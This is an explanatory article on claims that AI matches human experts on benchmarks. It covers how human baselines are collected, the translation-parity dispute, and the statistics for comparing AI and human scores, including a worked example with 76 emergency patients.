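# Claims that AI matches or beats human experts on benchmarks: how they are made and whether they hold

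## What it means to say that AI matches experts

Expert parity is the claim that an AI system does at least as well as qualified specialists on a stated task. Developers, researchers and journalists have made this claim about many kinds of work, including translation, medical diagnosis, legal work and programming. The evidence usually comes from a test in which people and an AI system answer the same questions, someone scores both sets of answers, and the AI scores at least as high as the people.

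A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Each question, case or task in it is called an item. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests, which is about right. The human baseline is the score a group of people gets on the benchmark. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine learning researchers by convention treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, beats that baseline.

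The multiple-choice theory test that learner drivers sit in many countries can serve as a benchmark, with each question as an item. If twenty driving instructors average 46 out of 50 and an AI model scores 48, the model has beaten the human baseline of 46. How much this result matters depends partly on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The theory test has low construct validity if high marks come from memorising the published questions rather than knowing the rules of the road. The result's importance also depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in other settings, such as on a wet road at night.

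### Four claims of rising strength

"The AI matched the instructors" could mean any of these:

1. The model outscored these twenty instructors on these fifty questions.
2. It would outscore driving instructors in general on questions of this kind.
3. It can do the job that driving instructors do.
4. Using it gives results at least as good in practice: learners who train with it drive as safely as learners who train with an instructor.

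A researcher who claims only that the model outscored these particular instructors still needs a correct answer key, and the same items and scoring for both sides. Published comparisons do not always meet these conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) found that on almost every task in SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests, people had answered a small sample of the items while the systems had answered all of them.

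The result for these twenty instructors extends to instructors in general only if the twenty are reasonably typical of the profession, the fifty questions are typical of their kind, and there are enough of both that luck cannot explain the gap. The instructors must also have been trying to do well. The developers have to rule out contamination, meaning the presence of test items or their answers in the model's training data, because a model trained on these fifty questions may do much worse on another fifty.

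More questions of the same sort will not show that the model can do a driving instructor's job, because they leave out most of that job, such as watching a nervous seventeen-year-old approach a roundabout and deciding when to speak. Evidence that the model can do the job has to come from tests that include the hard-to-score parts of the work, and from checks that the model's marks reflect the ability in question and not some shortcut.

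Showing that an AI gets good results in practice requires testing it in practice. Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation: cheap standalone benchmarks for screening, simulated teamwork for quick design changes, and studies with real participants for systems close to deployment. They are interested in people working with AI, which complicates the ranking above. A tool that could never replace an instructor might still make learners safer when an instructor uses it. So good results in practice don't strictly require an AI that can do the whole job. Even an AI that can do the job may get poor results if people use it badly.

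### Early claims, 2015 to 2018

The first widely noticed claims of this kind in the deep learning era concerned images. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest required programs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In February 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported an error rate of 4.94%, against 5.1% for humans. (An answer counted as an error if the right label was not among five guesses.)

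The 5.1% error rate came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 more, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% wrong on 258 images. The organisers also gave an "optimistic" estimate of 2.4% for human error. The 2015 system's error rate was far below the second annotator's and slightly below the first's, but above the optimistic estimate. By 2017 the winning error rate had dropped to 2.25%, and the organisers ended the classification contest, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

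Many of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, or from forgetting that a category existed. He and colleagues said that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The benchmark's labels were also unreliable. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the images had several valid labels. Allowing five guesses hides some of these problems, but a gap of 0.16 percentage points is tiny compared with them.

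*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compared a Microsoft system with professional transcribers on recorded phone calls. The system got 5.8% of words wrong on calls between strangers (the Switchboard set) and 11.0% on calls between friends and family (CallHome). The professionals got 5.9% and 11.3% wrong. To measure professionals' error rate on an ordinary working day, the team added the test recordings to an outside transcription firm's weekly batch without comment.

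*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), from a rival team at IBM, measured how well transcribers could do when they took care. Three transcribers listened to the recordings several times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of them had word error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on family calls. Microsoft's system made more errors than that on both sets, and far more on family calls. The paper also notes that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data. Both human figures are correct, but Microsoft's describes routine professional work and IBM's describes careful professional work, so "human parity" could mean matching either one.

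In reading comprehension, the standard benchmark was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Systems passed its human score of 91.22, which came from crowd workers, in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). There were already reasons to doubt that the score measured comprehension. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), adding distracting sentences to the passages lowered the average score of sixteen models from 75% to 36%. Those models were weaker than the ones that passed the human score a year later. But *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) reports that systems which usually beat top human teams in live question-answering matches also failed badly on questions that people had written to trip them up.

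### The translation dispute

Machine translation is the most instructive of these early cases because the team that claimed parity released its translations and ratings, and two other groups re-examined them within months.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Microsoft, defines parity statistically. A system has reached it if people's quality scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations. The test set was 2,001 sentences of news from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. For the human translations, the researchers paid a vendor for professional work done from scratch.

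Fifteen bilingual crowd workers then rated samples of the translations. Each worker saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, and the team mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive workers. The best Microsoft system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, a statistical tie. Google's public service scored 54.1.

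This was careful work by the standards of the field, and the team did not claim that the result would necessarily carry over to other languages or subjects. But the definition has an obvious weakness, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and an insensitive enough test will miss almost any difference. In five of the team's six rounds of rating, the professional translation had a slightly higher standardised score than every Microsoft system. The difference was never statistically significant, but a more sensitive test might have found a real gap.

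For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) took the same human and machine translations but kept only articles originally written in Chinese. They hired professional translators, with 13.7 years of experience on average, to compare the two versions side by side and pick the better one or call a tie. Four judged adequacy, or which version better expresses the meaning of the Chinese. Four judged fluency, or which version is better English, without seeing the Chinese. Each rater judged some isolated sentences and some whole articles.

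| Judged on | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals rated single sentences for adequacy, they found no significant difference between the human and machine translations, just as the crowd workers had, so better raters alone did not overturn the result. When they rated whole articles for adequacy, they showed a significant preference for the human translation. They also preferred the human translation for fluency, both in single sentences and in whole articles. Microsoft's raters had scored only meaning, not fluency.

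Rating sentences in isolation can hide errors that are clear in the full text, as happened with a six-sentence article about an app. The human translator always called the app "WeChat Move the Car", but the machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The changing names would confuse a reader of the article, but a rater who sees only one sentence has little evidence of the problem. The study was small, though, and its raters often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

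The test set had a separate problem. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. The conference organisers had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which should make it easier for a machine to translate. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers ranked the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 49 articles, reading each article in order with the neighbouring sentences visible. A rating method then converted the rankings into a single score for each translation. On text originally in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher than Microsoft's, at 1.94 to 1.20. On text originally in English, Microsoft's system scored slightly higher,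 at 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

Expertise also mattered here. The professionals put the human translation ahead by 2.25 to 1.20, while the other raters put it ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94. The most telling result came from Microsoft's own crowd ratings. Toral and colleagues kept only the ratings of sentences originally written in Chinese and found the human translation significantly ahead there too.

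The two groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), which counted errors in 150 sentences, each seen in its context. The machine translation had at least one error in 118 of them, and the professional translation in 81. The groups also bought a second professional translation from another vendor, whose staff had polished the English. Raters of whole articles preferred the first professional's version to the second's on adequacy by 64% to 27%, a much wider margin than the first professional had over the machine. The machine was not significantly worse than the second professional on adequacy for whole articles. A finding that a system had reached "professional" adequacy could therefore depend on which professional's translation it was compared with.

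These studies used few raters, one kind of text and one language pair, but a larger evaluation gives them some support. At WMT in 2018, a system outscored the human translation from English into Czech. The next year the organisers used only original source texts and let raters see the surrounding document, and the same system scored significantly worse than the human. Hassan and colleagues had shown that crowd workers, judging sentence by sentence, could not separate their 2018 system from one set of professional translations on a test set that was half back-translation. That is a real result, but it falls well short of showing that the system could do a news translator's job.

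### The steps of a comparison

Each of these disputes turned on a choice that someone made in setting up or reading the comparison. A reader who meets a new parity claim can check the same choices:

1. Who the people were, how many took part, and what training, pay and instructions they had.
2. How the researchers compared the two scores, and whether "no significant difference" is standing in for "equally good".
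3. What time, tools and information each side had.
4. Who or what graded the answers, and how reliable the answer key was.
5. Whether a model could score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the items, without the ability that the test is meant to measure.
6. How far the result carries over to the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers, and to forecasts of AI progress.

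## How human baselines are collected

Most language-model benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced such benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 32.4% compared models with people. Anyone who claims expert parity on one of the other benchmarks has to get a human score from elsewhere.

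To collect a baseline, researchers decide what kind of people to test, recruit them, check their qualifications, and teach them the test format. They also choose which items each person sees, set the pay, and combine everyone's answers into a single score. Any of these choices can shift that score enough to change whether the AI or the humans score higher.

### Who counts as an expert

A human score on the driving theory test could come from instructors, examiners, new drivers or people who answer an online advert. Any of these groups would provide a "human baseline", but only scores from instructors or examiners could support a claim that AI matches experts.

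Some expert baselines are estimated without testing any experts. MMLU is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and its "expert" score of 89.8% has served as a target for language models. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated that score from how well candidates at the 95th percentile do on the real exams behind the questions. On the US medical licensing exam, for example, such candidates get about 87%. Where the team could find no such figure, they made what they call "an educated guess". They did test ordinary people, recruiting workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These workers got 34.5% right, where guessing would get 25%.

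This was a reasonable way to get a rough target, and the paper describes it openly. But the number is an estimate for strong exam candidates, and many people who take a licensing exam are still students or trainees. It is also based on official exams, whereas the MMLU questions came from free online sources and include practice questions.

Later papers made the figure look more certain than it was. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's Gopher model, lists 89.8% in a table as "average human expert performance". The text explains that the figure is an estimate from published exam results, averaged over the subjects, but a reader who sees only the table would probably think that someone had tested a group of experts and averaged their scores. A developer whose model scores 90% on MMLU can say that it passed the estimate, but doesn't know whether it beat experts on those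 questions, because nobody in this comparison gave the questions to experts.

### Recruiting, screening and training

When researchers do test people, they often use crowd workers, who are cheap to hire and suit tests of everyday reading. Declerck and colleagues traced where the human scores in SuperGLUE came from and found that the requirements for taking part varied widely between tasks.

For ReCoRD, a reading task, the researchers hired 2,257 Mechanical Turk workers. Each needed at least 50 past jobs and a 95% approval rate, which suggests that a worker is reliable but is weak evidence of how well they read. For RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, workers practised on 20 examples and had to get at least 65% right. The filter was stricter for six other tasks, where workers practised on up to 30 examples and only those who did at least as well as the median worker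 went on to the real test.

SuperGLUE's human baselines come from anyone with a decent work history on some tasks and from the better half of a trained group on others. Neither choice is wrong, but a stricter filter raises the human score, and readers can't see this difference on a leaderboard that shows one "human baseline" row for all ten tasks.

Training matters for specialists too, because they can know a subject well and still be new to the test. Of the two ImageNet annotators, the one who practised more had less than half the other's error rate.

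GPQA, a 2023 set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, recruited its experts more carefully. It hired freelance contractors who had a PhD in the relevant field or were working towards one. Some wrote questions, and others in the same field tried to answer them. To check that the answers were hard to look up, skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with full use of the web.

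Question writers earned bonuses when fellow experts got their questions right and people outside the field got them wrong. The people answering earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave experts a good reason to spend half an hour on a hard chemistry problem instead of guessing.

### Items and pay

The table shows how four of the SuperGLUE human baselines were collected. The task in WiC is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. MultiRC consists of questions about a paragraph, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The last column gives the highest score among the five leading systems that Declerck and colleagues list.

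| Task | Items people answered | How the answers became one score | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of four people | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Majority vote of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority vote of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | 100, about 3% of the test | Majority vote of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |

The people who took BoolQ answered only 100 questions, so the 3.4-point gap between them and the best system amounts to three or four questions. A slightly easier sample could have closed the gap. Researchers can easily remove part of this problem by also reporting the system's score on the same 100 questions.

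Pay varied as much as the entry requirements. The ReCoRD workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while workers on the six tasks with the tougher filter earned $23.75. MultiRC does not report its pay. SQuAD, the reading test from the previous section, paid $9 an hour in its first version and advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. The second version paid $10.50 an hour and allowed a minute per question.

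Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay held some of these scores down. They point to ReCoRD, and to MultiRC, where people got 18.2% of simple two-way choices wrong. This is plausible but still a guess, because the comparison includes no second group that did the same task for higher pay. Confusing questions or mistakes in the answer key could also explain the errors. It is fairly clear, though, that people who hurry or stop caring lower the human score, which makes the AI look better.

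### Turning answers into one score

Majority voting usually produces a higher score than averaging. Suppose five people each get 80% of questions with two possible answers right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average is 80%, but the majority answer will be right about 94% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because people tend to get the same questions wrong. Still, beating the RTE baseline means outscoring the majority vote of a five-person panel, while beating the WiC baseline only means outscoring a typical individual.

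For the first version of SQuAD, the researchers collected at least three answers to each question, treated one as the human's attempt and the rest as the correct answers, and looked for a match. A sensible answer could lose marks because it highlighted slightly different words from the others. Declerck and colleagues think that this probably understated human ability. The second version instead took a majority vote over about five answers per question. Counting only exact matches, the best systems beat people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The second version also added questions with no answer, so the change in scoring may explain only part of the difference.

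In GPQA, it is hard to decide what counts as a human mistake. When experts answered one another's questions, they agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. For some of the other 35%, the answer key may be wrong or disputable, in which case the expert made no mistake. For others, the expert slipped or lacked knowledge that a colleague in the same subfield would have.

GPQA had experts review the correct answer and its explanation after answering each question. Excluding the clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight raises the expert score to 74%. A model that scored 70% on the same questions would beat the experts' original score but not the adjusted one.

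The 65% figure is the right measure of how a qualified person performs on the test, because it counts all their mistakes, as model scores do. The 74% figure is a better measure of how many questions have an answer that experts will accept. Using it as the human score in a comparison with models favors the humans, because it excludes mistakes they later retracted.

Developers mostly report results on a smaller set called GPQA Diamond. The team kept only questions that most of the outsiders failed and on which the experts either agreed with the answer key or could explain their error. The original experts' answers can't provide a fair baseline for this set, because the team used them to choose the questions. OpenAI later recruited new experts with PhDs to take Diamond, and they scored about 70%.

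The choice of baseline no longer determines whether the best current models score higher than human experts. By September 2026, the top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, and the company had stopped running the test on new models because scores had bunched near the top. The choice still affects when models are said to have overtaken experts, and therefore any trend line that uses that date.

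### TasteVal: the best of a few strong researchers

Three comparisons from 2026 show that careful researchers still collect human baselines in very different ways. The most expensive, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), tests how well models plan machine learning research. On each of its eight research problems, a person or a model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same AI coding agent writes and runs the code for everyone. People and models each get 40 hours of computing time on a single high-end chip.

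Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their problems, whose recent employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median participant then worked for 67 hours, and the average attempt cost $9,123, including wages at $119 an hour.

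At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's final results beat the baseline by a smaller margin, averaging 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

Using the best human attempt makes the result more impressive, because the model's figure is an average over six runs per problem. But only about three people attempted each problem, and one more might have found a much better solution, which would have raised the human baseline. The interval doesn't account for this possibility because the calculation treats the human attempts as fixed.

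The human participants also had trouble with the set-up. An automatic monitor checked every experiment description before the coding agent saw it, and it rejected an average of 5.6 proposals per human attempt, against about 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the human rejections were for vague descriptions. The rejection rate fell by 69% between the first ten hours of computing time and the last ten, so people were still learning the format as they worked. Jaffe and Sherburn fairly reply that rejected proposals used no computing time, but they did take up the participants' time and patience. A practice problem might have helped more than some of the paid reading.

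The study supports the claim that Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than the best of a few well-qualified researchers on small problems with fast, clear scoring. The result doesn't extend to research judgement as a whole, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone the problem to solve, and they acknowledge that choosing problems worth solving is a large part of that judgement.

### AppSci-Bench: people with AI help

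*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can build AI agents for businesses. In each of seven tasks, the builder interviews a simulated customer, works out what the customer needs, and writes an agent to do the job, such as checking supplier invoices against contracts.

Two people attempted each task, with a soft limit of four hours. Neither had written the task, and both were allowed to use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The team compared their scores with the average score from three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 working alone.

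| Task | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide decks | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Sales and customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

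Averaged over the seven tasks, Opus 4.8 scores 0.54. The weaker human attempts average 0.49, the stronger ones 0.66, and all of them together 0.58, so whether the model beats the humans depends on which attempts you count. On customer call records the two people differed by 0.29, which is larger than the gap between the model and the average person on any task. Two people are enough to show that a task is doable and roughly how hard it is, but far too few to show how well applied scientists in general would do.

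The people had Opus 4.8 helping them, so the comparison is closer to measuring what a person adds to the model than to measuring humans against AI. The people used Claude Code, while the model working alone used a different scaffold (the software, prompts and tools around a model). The team found that models tended to do better in their developers' own scaffolds, so some of the human advantage may come from Claude Code. The model's average also leaves out any failed attempts, which could make the human advantage look smaller than it is.

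The most informative human result may be from the interviews, where the participants drew out 83% of the customer's requirements and the best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out 65%. That fits with how they worked, since the participants kept going back to the customer with new questions as they built, whereas the model tended to ask its questions first and then build. Srivastava and colleagues describe each human attempt as a point of comparison and don't claim that the model has reached expert level.

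### Mercor: twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data and evaluation to AI developers, got a much starker result when it tested twelve licensed accountants (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). Each accountant worked on four month-end scenarios, which required searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. Mercor has a commercial interest in how people think about benchmarks, although Barton is frank about the study's limits.

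The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual results ranging from 0% to about 90%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but a person can't improve on the score of a model that gets 100% on its own.

The gap is so wide that the small number of people hardly matters. It is harder to say what a score of 37% means, because licensed accountants close companies' books every month, and their employers would notice if nearly two thirds of the work was wrong.

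Barton explains much of the result. The tasks were first written to stump AI models, and their authors included realistic details that were easy to miss. The effects of missing them compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous experience with the company. The task authors had predicted scores of only 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one.

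Mercor claims in its headline that AI outperforms "junior accountants", but the twelve participants had about five and a half years of experience on average, and some firms would not call such people junior. The label makes little difference here because 100% is higher than either of those predictions, but it could change the result if the scores were closer.

The accountants took simplified versions of tasks from Mercor's published accounting benchmark, so the 37% isn't comparable to a model's score on the full benchmark. Barton explains that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to write, and that one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. This suggests that human baselines will get harder to collect as the tests get harder.

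Mercor can fairly say that Opus 5 is faster and more accurate than licensed accountants working alone on unfamiliar files, when the task is well defined and the scoring is strict. The finding is substantial, especially given the model's low cost. Barton agrees that it doesn't show accountants are replaceable, because the test didn't cover client communication or knowing which questions to ask.

Different rules for building the baseline would have changed Mercor's numbers more than its conclusion. If the company had used the best attempt, as TasteVal does, the human score could have reached 90% on some tasks. If it had allowed AI help, as AppSci-Bench does, the accountants might have scored close to 100%, and Mercor would have had no contest to report.

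### What the guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, gives the most specific advice. It asks developers who use a human baseline to publish the human statistics and list any differences between the human and model versions of the test. They must also justify any summary figure, such as one based on best attempts, that is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference, such as older models' scores or expert judgement. An estimate like MMLU's 89.8% would be better presented as one of these other reference points than in a table row labelled "human".

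Governments have said less about human baselines. In 2026 the *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators who compare AI with an alternative to look for validated baselines that are "statistically robust". The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore. The guide builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was open for public comment until the end of March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as only beginning to emerge.

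The network's advice is sound but lacks detail. Its passage on baselines gives no minimum number of participants and doesn't discuss pay or training. The guide is for people who run existing automated tests, and it doesn't cover how to build a new test or assess whether a system performs at a professional level. An evaluator who finds a baseline with two people per task would have good reason to doubt it, but would have to decide alone how many people are enough.

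## How the two scores are compared statistically

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included any statistical testing, so a reader of a parity claim usually has just the two scores to compare. The gap between them depends on which human score the researchers chose, and it might have been different with other test items or other participants.

### Average, best, vote or team

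Suppose that five driving instructors and a model answer five yes-or-no questions from the theory test, with these imaginary results:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| Instructor B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 3 |
| Instructor C | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 3 |
| Instructor D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 3 |
| Instructor E | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 3 |
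| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Model | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |

The model's score of 4 beats the instructors' average of 3.2. It ties with the best instructor and loses to the majority vote, which gets every question right because the instructors miss different questions. A developer could also accurately say that the model outscored 80% of the instructors.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had 4.5 hours to solve 23 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, since overtaken by newer models, solved 22% of them. The average team solved 19% and the best team 26%. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

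Epoch AI thinks the fair human score for the contest lies somewhere between 19% and 35%. The team average is a bit low because no team had experts in all four of the advanced fields. The combined score is too high because it counts eight human attempts at each problem but only one by the model. Extra attempts help models too. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, but 17% if a success in either run counts.

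Doctors can be scored as a group without working together. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* combines individual diagnoses into group ones. In one version, a doctor's first-listed diagnosis earns one point, the second half a point and the third one-third of a point, and the group's answer is the diagnosis with the most points. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that lists combined in a broadly similar way were more accurate than individual physicians, even when the group had only two members, and that accuracy kept improving up to groups of nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat single specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. So a model that beats a specialist might still lose to the combined answers of a few nonspecialists.

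Some human baselines fall between average and best performance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, has ten members of the public try each game. Its designers rank the people who finished a level by how few actions they took, and use the middle finisher as the baseline (the third, if four or five people finished). People who never finished don't count, so on a hard level the baseline can be the third best of ten people. The scoring also squares the ratio of human to AI actions, so an AI system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline person gets 25% for the level.

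*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) recommends placing a model within the whole distribution of human performance instead of comparing it with a single point on that distribution. The resulting percentile is more informative, but it still depends on who is in the comparison group, such as everyone who sat a bar exam or everyone who entered a programming contest.

For most claims about professional work, the AI is best compared with whoever it would replace or assist. That is usually one ordinary practitioner, but in a screening programme where two radiologists read every mammogram, it is the two radiologists together.

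### Error from items and error from people

The items in a benchmark are a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this sampling error. For a model that gets a proportion *p* of *n* items right, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 questions right, where the standard error is 4 percentage points. A 95% interval, the usual range of plausible values for the true score, extends about two standard errors each way, so here it runs from roughly 42% to 58%.

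The people are a sample too. When *m* experts all answer the same *n* items, the variance (the square of the standard error) of their average score is approximately

variance between people / *m* + variance between items / *n*

More items shrink the second term but not the first. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites an earlier test in which five physicians averaged 66%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Part of that spread is probably luck, but if doctors' true abilities did vary by this much, the average of two doctors would have a standard error of at least 13/√2, or about 9 points, and a 95% interval of about 18 points each way. Giving the two doctors ten thousand cases would not reduce the error that comes from differences between doctors, but testing fifty doctors would bring it below 2 points. The TasteVal interval left out this error.

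A comparison of two scores can go badly wrong if researchers treat answers from the same person or about the same case as independent. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of AI software that reads X-rays of cats and dogs, objects that the study's statistical test treated more than 16,000 findings as independent. The findings came from 11 radiologists reading many of the same 50 cases. An unclear X-ray can mislead several radiologists, and a careless radiologist will make mistakes on many X-rays. The study's results therefore probably look more statistically significant than they are.

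A better analysis estimates both kinds of variation. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* did this for 42 physicians who each diagnosed 40 cases twice, first without AI suggestions and then with them. Its statistical model accounted for differences in physicians' skill, differences in the cases' difficulty, and particular physicians doing unusually well or badly on particular cases, so it didn't treat the 3,360 diagnoses as independent.

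A model's score also varies between runs, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026) reports that this variation can be larger than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but ten runs on 76 cases still provide a sample of only 76 cases. *evalci* notes that standard errors that account for such repetition can be more than three times as large as those researchers typically report.

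### A worked example with 76 emergency patients

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two internal medicine physicians on real emergency patients. The model and the physicians read the same notes and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them.

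*Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that at triage, when little is known beyond a nurse's first notes, o1's list included the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases. The physicians scored 55.3% and 50.0%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called this "a genuine gap" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

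In whole cases, the model got 51 right and the better physician 42, a gap of 9 cases or 11.8 points. The simplest calculation pretends that the model and the physician saw different patients and adds the two variances:

√(0.671 × 0.329/76 + 0.553 × 0.447/76) = 0.078

The 95% interval is 11.8 points plus or minus 1.96 × 7.8, which runs from about −4 to +27. The interval includes zero, so on this calculation the gap could be due to chance.

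But they saw the same patients, and a paired analysis uses that fact. Score each case +1 if only the model got it right, −1 if only the physician did, and 0 if they both succeeded or both failed. Call the number of +1 cases *b* and the number of −1 cases *c*. The average score is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is just the gap, and its variance is

[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*²

Cases on which the two agree add nothing to *b* or *c*, so the more often they agree, the narrower the interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison when testing two models. The published percentages fix *b* − *c* at 9 but don't reveal *b* and *c* themselves, and both of these possibilities fit:

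| | Only model right (*b*) | Only physician right (*c*) | Both right | Neither right | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly agree | 12 | 3 | 39 | 22 | +2 to +21 |
| They often disagree | 21 | 12 | 30 | 13 | −3 to +26 |

The model's lead is statistically significant in the first scenario but not in the second. It stops being significant when the physician solves about seven of the cases that the model missed.

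For the emergency cases, the preprint reports only the proportions of successful lists and does not test the differences. It covers 79 cases instead of 76 and gives 65.8% for the model and 54.4% for the better physician, again a gap of 9 cases. Brodeur and colleagues did use a paired test on 70 published teaching cases, where o1-preview beat the older GPT-4 by 88.6% to 72.9%. The difference was significant (p = 0.015) on that test, which also uses only *b* and *c*.

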